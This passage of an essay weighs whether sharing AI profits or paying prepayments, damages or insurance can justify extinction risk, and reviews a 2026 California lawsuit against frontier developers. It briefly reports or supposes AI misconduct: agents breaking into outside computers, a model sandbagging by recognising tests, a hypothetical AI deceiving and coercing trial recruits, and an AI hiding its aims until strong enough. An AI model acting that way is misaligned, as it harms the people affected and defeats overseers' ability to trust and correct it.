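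Bostrom and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for benefits only if things turn out well. But then the condition requires nothing of the developer if there is a catastrophe, and beforehand anyone can check only whether the developer has made a binding commitment to share the gains.

Requiring a binding commitment to share the gains has the advantage that people can inspect the commitment before the risky step. But a developer can fully meet this condition at any level of risk. Suppose every AI company signs an enforceable contract to share its gains equally with all of humanity. If the risk of extinction rose from 10% to 90%, building AI would become far worse than the status quo, but the contract would be just as binding.

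A higher risk of extinction even makes the promise cheaper on average. A company that promises to pay out $1 trillion if its AI succeeds would pay an average of $900 billion at a 10% risk of extinction, but only $100 billion at a 90% risk. If a promise were enough to get permission, the most dangerous projects would get it at the lowest expected cost.

If the gamble must improve each person's prospects, the risk of extinction has to be weighed against her gains. On Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone whose consumption would double benefits from the gamble only if the risk is below 7.7%. For someone whose consumption would rise by 10%, the risk must be below 1.5%. Someone who would receive nothing is made worse off by any risk. The maximum permissible risk therefore depends on the person who would gain least, and a developer can raise it by giving her a larger gain.

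This is the most defensible version of the permission, and it fits Hansson's phrase about a system that works to a person's advantage. But it still permits unnecessary risk. Suppose a developer could halve the 10% risk by spending another year on safety, with almost no loss to anyone. Building AI would then be worth 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 instead of 6.3. Building it without the extra year would still improve everyone's prospects, so the condition permits the full 10% risk.

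Improving someone's prospects is not the same as getting her agreement, as the surgeon with the unwilling patient shows. Paying her a dividend doesn't secure her agreement either, because she would still face the risk if she returned the cheque. Häggström reports that Hansson thinks it inappropriate to speak of informed consent where individuals have no right to opt out. Häggström instead wants majority agreement, which would have to come from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well.

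### What the schemes would pay, and when

The best-known detailed proposal for sharing AI's profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in a 2020 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that it could hardly earn them without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The donation depends on the size of the company's profits relative to world output, so a company that is merely very successful would owe little or nothing.

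The clause pays nothing if catastrophe occurs, and it might also pay nothing in many cases where humanity survives. If several companies built equally good AI and competed on price, most of the gains would go to their customers, and perhaps no company would earn enough to trigger a payment. People would still benefit from cheaper medicine and services, but those who could not afford them would receive no donation.

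Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) instead proposed taxing capital and giving citizens ownership. Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a distribution. A public wealth fund that held shares in AI companies could pay out similarly. By contrast, the token tax proposed in the 2026 position paper would raise money for governments as people use AI, and the governments would decide what to do with it.

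| Scheme | What it pays | When it pays | If AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Part of a company's extreme profits | After the company earns them | Nothing |
| Equity fund | Cash and shares for adult citizens | Every year once the fund exists | Nothing further |
| Token tax | Revenue for governments | As people use AI | Nothing further |

Unlike the Windfall Clause, an equity fund or a token tax could pay people something before anyone knew whether more advanced AI was safe. But all three would make their largest payments only after AI had made the economy much richer. If people survived but permanently lost power, all three would work only if someone could still enforce them.

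National schemes also leave out most of the world. An American fund for American citizens would give nothing to the girl in Azerbaijan, although she would face the same risk. Her own government could tax AI use, but the tax would raise little if few people there used AI. A company's promise to share gains only with its own country therefore would not satisfy any of the three readings for everyone at risk. The Windfall Clause is better because its donations could go to people anywhere.

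None of these schemes sets a limit on the danger. Their designers meant them to distribute money, so the lack of a limit is a problem only if someone offers a scheme as the reason the gamble is permissible.

### What a California court would weigh

In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the most advanced ones they had on 12 November 2026. They also want it to forbid AI systems that autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable AI.

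The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- using AI to build ever more capable versions of itself
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
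- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

The opening paragraphs of Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) focus on AI's dangers without weighing them against its usefulness. The plaintiffs describe AI agents that broke into outside computer systems, and they argue that the companies neither understand nor reliably control what they build. They call the companies' own estimates of disaster "intolerably high odds", which suggests a limit on risk rather than a comparison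 with benefits. Almost the only benefit they mention there comes from Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "great companies" would be created in the meantime, so those companies' early profits would come before the catastrophe.

The law does leave room for weighing, however. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, and for many laws the usefulness of the practice is no defence. A company that broke into a hospital's database could not excuse itself by promising the patients a dividend. But whether a practice is "unfair" is a more open question, and California's courts have used several tests to answer it:

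- In *Motors, Inc. v. Times Mirror Co.* (1980), a state appeal court weighed the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm to the alleged victim.
- Other courts ask whether the conduct offends a public policy that a specific law or regulation expresses.
- In *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), another appeal court borrowed a federal test. It asks whether consumers suffer a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

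Public nuisance claims involve a similar comparison. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court explained that judging whether an interference is unreasonable means comparing an activity's social usefulness with the gravity of the harm it does.

These comparisons are about whether expected gains outweigh expected losses. None of them requires that a benefit reach the victim in the outcome where she is harmed, so the companies would not lose merely because the dead cannot benefit from a cancer drug. They could argue that the drug is part of what makes their conduct useful. The plaintiffs could fairly reply that the court must then multiply the drug's value by the chance that people survive to take it. With the utilities in the payoff table, the companies would then win at a 10% risk of extinction and narrowly lose at 15%.

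The order that the plaintiffs want also affects which benefits and harms count. It would leave today's models in use, so neither side could rely on the good or harm those models already do. The companies would have to show that more capable models would add benefits, and the plaintiffs would have to show that more capable models would make things worse.

A promise to share the gains would probably help the companies only a little. It might help under the federal-style test, which is concerned with benefits to consumers or competition and may give little weight to profits that shareholders keep. It could also make AI more useful in a broader sense, because money does more good for poor people than for rich ones. But it would not reduce the gravity of the harm, and people still could not reasonably avoid the injury, since nobody can opt out of extinction.

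Compensation is also unlikely for some disasters short of extinction. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote a document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bostrom and colleagues designed their principle for this kind of case. The lack of compensation is also a good reason to seek an order that prevents the harm, since the Unfair Competition Law allows such orders but not damages.

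The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, reports that the nonprofits say AI's advances forced them to divert resources from planned work. That loss is tiny compared with the deaths they fear, but they have already suffered it and can prove it with their accounts. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks it is much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. He points out that society permits aircraft and medicines without complete certainty about their safety, because people can assess and manage the risks. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

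Two related cases show what a condition on risk might look like. Claims Journal reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. Both requests would let development continue under safety conditions that a company could not meet by giving away its profits.

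### A separate limit on the risk

Sharing the gains fairly isn't enough to make a risk acceptable, because a developer can change how it shares the gains without changing the risk, and vice versa. A company could give away all its profits and leave its extinction risk at 10%, or cut the risk to one in a billion and keep all the profits. Permission should therefore require both that the risk is below a limit and that the people exposed to it get a fair share of the gains. Doing very well on one condition should not make up for failing the other.

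AI companies have already used limits that ignore benefits. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which rated each model's dangerous abilities in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. The worst of the four ratings became the model's overall rating, which determined whether OpenAI could release it. Safety in three areas therefore could not offset danger in the fourth, and the rating did not include the model's expected revenue.

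This limit was weak because OpenAI set it for itself and because it measured what a model could do rather than the probability of extinction. In August 2025, Häggström also doubted that such tests could show a model to be safe. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users kept discovering new abilities in models many months after their release. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. When OpenAI updated its framework, it listed this ability among those it was still researching and did not yet test for.

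Those are reasons to demand better evidence, perhaps from outsiders who do not profit from a release. They do not support replacing the limit with a promise to share, which requires no evidence of safety.

Supporters of sharing can reply that a limit on risk is not enough either. Suppose an AI project carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and that this is below any reasonable limit. The girl in Azerbaijan would still be slightly worse off if she had no share in the gains, and the developer could not tell her it had taken the risk for her sake. At the value of life used in Jones's figures, an American would want about $10 to accept such a risk. A developer that expects to earn billions has little excuse for not providing even that much, especially since sharing is easiest to afford when the risk is small.

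This reply is right, except that Hansson's criterion does not require the girl to gain from this particular project if it belongs to a wider system that treats her fairly and leaves her better off. That is a reasonable answer for a risk as small as one in a million, provided such a system exists. A child who gets little from the world's medicine and technology, and has no say in the risks that richer countries take, could reasonably doubt that it does.

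Sharing might also lower the risk, because the people in charge of AI would gain less by taking it. According to Jones's formula, someone who starts with average American consumption and expects to become immensely rich from AI should accept a risk of up to 14.3%. If sharing meant she could only double her consumption, she should accept no more than 7.7%. Owners who had to give away most of a windfall would therefore have less reason to hurry, while still having just as much to lose. But they might be less cautious than the formula assumes, or might want the power and fame of being first more than the money, so a government could not rely on this effect to keep the risk below its limit.

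## Payments made before the outcome is known

A developer could also pay people before taking the risky step. A *prepayment* is a benefit people receive before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, so they have it even in the states where AI later kills them. Premise 1 is false of prepayments, as it is of the gains people already get from present AI. A prepayment also seems to meet the condition in premise 3, since the people who will lose have it in the state where they lose, although money is useful to them only if they have time to spend it.

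### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will end the world has to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect the winnings afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, which Caplan describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, even if AI has taken all power from them.

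| | Humanity survives to 2030 | AI ends the world first |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Receives $100 in 2017, pays $200 in 2030 | Receives $100 in 2017 |
| Caplan | Pays $100 in 2017, receives $200 in 2030 | Pays $100 in 2017 |

In effect, Yudkowsky has taken out a loan that he repays only if humanity survives. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. If safe investments earn 2%, $100 grows to about $129. The bet then makes financial sense for Yudkowsky if he thinks the world has more than a 35% chance of ending by 2030, and for Caplan if he thinks the chance is lower.

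In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world lasts until the same date. This is equivalent to an interest rate of at least 19% a year. Colbourn made a larger bet in 2024, when his opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. In return, Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

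Caplan thinks people who expect AI to kill everyone would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their last years if they took their view seriously, and he says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. But extra money does little for someone with a short time left. On Jones's formula with γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption for one year is worth about as much to her as one extra month of ordinary life. She would also have to repay the loan if she turned out to be wrong. Colbourn had a better use for his prepayment in 2024, which was to support PauseAI's campaign. If the campaign makes a catastrophe less likely, the money could help save people who would otherwise have died in it.

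### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023, Nate Soares suggested a much larger prepayment, which he called "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance would not discourage a company from risking extinction, because an insurer would sell it a cheap policy against destroying the world, knowing that nobody would ever make a claim. Soares therefore argued that developers should immediately pay everyone they endanger, in exchange for being allowed to impose the risk. He compared this to aircraft, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses they fly over. A homeowner might reasonably accept a small payment for that danger.

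Paying before the outcome is known is more like buying permission than buying insurance. It has an advantage over a promise to share future profits, because that promise costs a developer less on average the more likely its AI is to kill everyone. If the prepayment is based on the risk, developers of more dangerous projects have to pay more, whether or not humanity survives.

Soares proposed this as a principle but did not work out a scheme. He doubts that the world could run one, and he wants governments to agree to shut down AI development instead. He would also let developers pay partly with a share of what their technology might earn, which brings back the original problem. A company that had promised humanity 90% of the wealth from superintelligence could raise its offer to 91% and call the difference its premium, but nobody would receive that money today, or at all if AI killed everyone.

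### The price of a 1% risk

One way to set the premium is to use the *value of a statistical life*, which helps governments decide how much to spend on safety. *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages* (Frankel and Linke, 1991) gives the example of 1,000 workers who each accept an extra $2,000 a year for a job that is expected to kill one of them each year. Together they receive $2 million for each expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $2 million. This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $2 million.

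American officials use much higher figures today. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. At Jones's round figure of $10 million, a developer would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% risk of death. Paying 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Paying eight billion people at the same rate would cost $800 trillion, about seven years of the world's output.

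By Jones's formula, $100,000 roughly compensates someone with 40 years left to live for a 1% risk of losing those years. If she normally consumes $40,000 a year and spends the payment evenly, she has an extra $2,500 a year. Over 40 years, this is worth as much to her as 4.7 more months of ordinary life, while the risk shortens her life by 4.8 months on average.

But suppose AI kills everyone a year after she receives the money. She will have spent only $2,500 of it, which was worth about three and a half extra days of life to her. If she had spent the whole $100,000 in that year, it would have been worth about six weeks. Either way, she loses the other 39 years. She receives the money whether or not humanity survives, but almost all of its value to her depends on her surviving. Moving the payment forward therefore does much less than it first seems to weaken the argument that benefits cannot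 offset extinction.

### Why larger risks cost disproportionately more

If a 1% risk costs $100,000, a 10% risk may cost more than $1 million. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff illustrates this in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* with a game of Russian roulette in which the gun can have any number of chambers. Most people might play for a small sum if the gun had two million chambers and one bullet. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, someone who would play that game for £1 should accept £1 million to play with two chambers and one bullet. Wolff sees nothing irrational in refusing, and he assumes that for many people no price would be high enough.

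Frankel and Linke likewise expect the compensation people demand to rise faster than the risk, perhaps without limit. Jones's formula implies the same, as the consumption multiples given earlier show. The table converts those multiples into dollars, again with γ = 2, for someone who normally consumes $40,000 a year and, if she survives, spends the payment evenly over 40 years.

| Risk of death | Price at $10 million per statistical life | Price on Jones's formula |
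|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $103,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $740,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $3.2 million |
| 14% | $1.4 million | $67 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | No sum is enough |

The two methods' results agree when the risk is 1% and differ threefold when it is 10%. A 15% risk is more than any amount of wealth could outweigh, and paying the wealth early does not raise that limit.

The price of very small risks is also uncertain. The judge Richard Posner suggested that people might demand nothing for bearing a small enough risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether a court could stop a particle collider that might destroy the Earth, rejects this. It argues that a life is worth the same however likely someone is to lose it, and it multiplies $5 million per life by the Earth's population. That may be a sensible way for a judge to measure a possible harm, but a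 developer who wants to buy people's permission has to offer what they would accept.

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) adds that the official figures do not come from risks of extinction. For comparison, she estimates that past US spending on deflecting asteroids implies a value of only about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of what she would expect from Jones's method. She suggests that people may mind extinction less than Jones assumes, or may find small probabilities hard to judge.

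However, the asteroid figure is a poor guide to what AI developers should pay. Wolff points out that nobody creates an asteroid for profit, whereas a new kind of power station creates a danger that people could choose to avoid and earns money that could pay for safety. He doubts people would be as relaxed about a power station that was as likely as the asteroid to kill 1.5 billion of them.

Regulators sometimes refuse to put a price on large risks. Wolff reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers it unacceptable to expose members of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. A 1% risk of death from AI, spread over ten years, would be about ten times that limit.

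### Damages that only survivors can collect

Unlike prepayment, lawsuits compensate victims or their heirs after the harm, and they require a working court and a defendant who can still pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction. Even a million deaths would bankrupt the AI's developer, because damages of $10 million per life would total $10 trillion. Since ten million deaths would also bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason to care which of the two its AI causes.

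Weil proposes that developers pay for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI that struggles to recruit people for a drug trial, so it deceives and coerces them into joining. The drug harms 100 people, who each receive $100,000 in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives another $20 million in *punitive damages*, which courts award to deter bad conduct.

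The developer would pay for the risk of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. But the money would go to only 100 people, so most of the people the AI endangered would get no compensation. If the court shared the $2 billion among everyone alive, each person would get 25 cents. Who gets the money matters little for Weil's purpose, which is to make developers more careful.

Even as a deterrent, punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure, but with ten, only ten times as large. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. If a company and its insurers could pay $1 trillion after each near miss, it would take 80,000 near misses per extinction to charge them the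 full cost. An AI that hid its aims until it was strong enough to succeed might cause no near misses.

Another difficulty is that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to estimate hidden risks inconsistently, and suspects that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would therefore base the damages mainly on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*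 (2026), warns that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. This is a serious problem because developers are often best placed to find those dangers.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger in a regular survey, and their estimates would determine the fee. The government would spend the money on safety research. This avoids waiting for a near miss and could reduce the risk. Trout describes the scheme as government insurance, but he admits in a footnote that nobody could hold a government to account after an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, the fee would therefore insure no one and would work only as a tax on dangerous projects.

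### Catastrophe bonds

Some disasters would leave plenty of survivors but cost more than insurers could pay. Insurers already deal with hurricanes and earthquakes of this kind by selling *catastrophe bonds*. In the AI Frontiers article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a fund, and investors would put money into it and earn a high yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they would get it back.

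Reti and Weil guess that the fund would lose an average of 2% of its money to disasters each year, and that investors would want a return of 10 to 14% for taking on an unfamiliar risk. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the fund could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

A fund like this could help the victims of a cyberattack that damaged a power grid, which is one of the examples they give. It would be far too small for a disaster with many deaths, since $500 million would cover only 50 deaths at $10 million each. But the money would already be in the fund when the disaster happened, so victims could collect it even if the developer went bankrupt. They might have to wait while someone establishes that the specified disaster has occurred. Court rulings would do this accurately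 but slowly. An automatic trigger, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

Reti and Weil also hope the bonds would make extinction less likely, because developers with better safety ratings would pay investors less. That could work if the ratings measured the relevant dangers. But investors would have little reason to demand a higher return for the risk of extinction, since if everyone died they would lose their other investments too. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers at a plausible price could reveal that AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. Strong sales would be much weaker evidence that AI was unlikely to kill everyone.

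CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for losses too large for private investors to cover. That law requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and caps their liability, so the public in effect bears any loss above the cap. The government could pay far more than any bond could, but it too could compensate people only if enough of the country survived.

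### Who could pay, and who would sell

No developer could afford $34 trillion, and even if one could, humanity cannot consume wealth that AI has not yet created. If every person received $100,000 tomorrow, prices would rise because the world would have no more houses, doctors or food than it has today. A developer can redistribute some existing wealth by borrowing from investors, who then spend less themselves, but it cannot provide a cancer drug that only a future AI could discover. Most of the AI dividend therefore has to come after the risky step.

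Prepayment is much more practical for small risks. Paying everyone in the world $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would cost $80 billion, which a large developer might be able to raise. The girl in Azerbaijan would then receive something for the risk even if the developer never made a profit. A developer that had to pay according to the risk would also have a strong reason to reduce it, since halving a 1% risk would save $50,000 for every person endangered.

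Some people would still refuse to sell, and they could not escape the risk of extinction the way a homeowner who dislikes aircraft can move away from an airport. If developers needed everyone's agreement, one person could stop the project, out of real fear or to hold out for more money. Soares's comparison with an ordinary trade would then fail in practice, because eight billion people will never all agree to the same deal. If a government set the price and overruled the people who refused, those people would be in the position of Nozick's woman with the broken arm, who received money for something she never agreed to. Young children could not agree, and people who are not yet born could neither agree nor be paid, although Soares asks whether developers should pay something on their behalf.

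Widespread agreement to take payment for a risk also would not prove that the risk was acceptable. Someone behind on her rent might take $1,000 to accept a danger she would refuse if she were richer or knew as much about it as the developer did. If AI then killed everyone, people who took the money would lose as many years of life as those who refused it.
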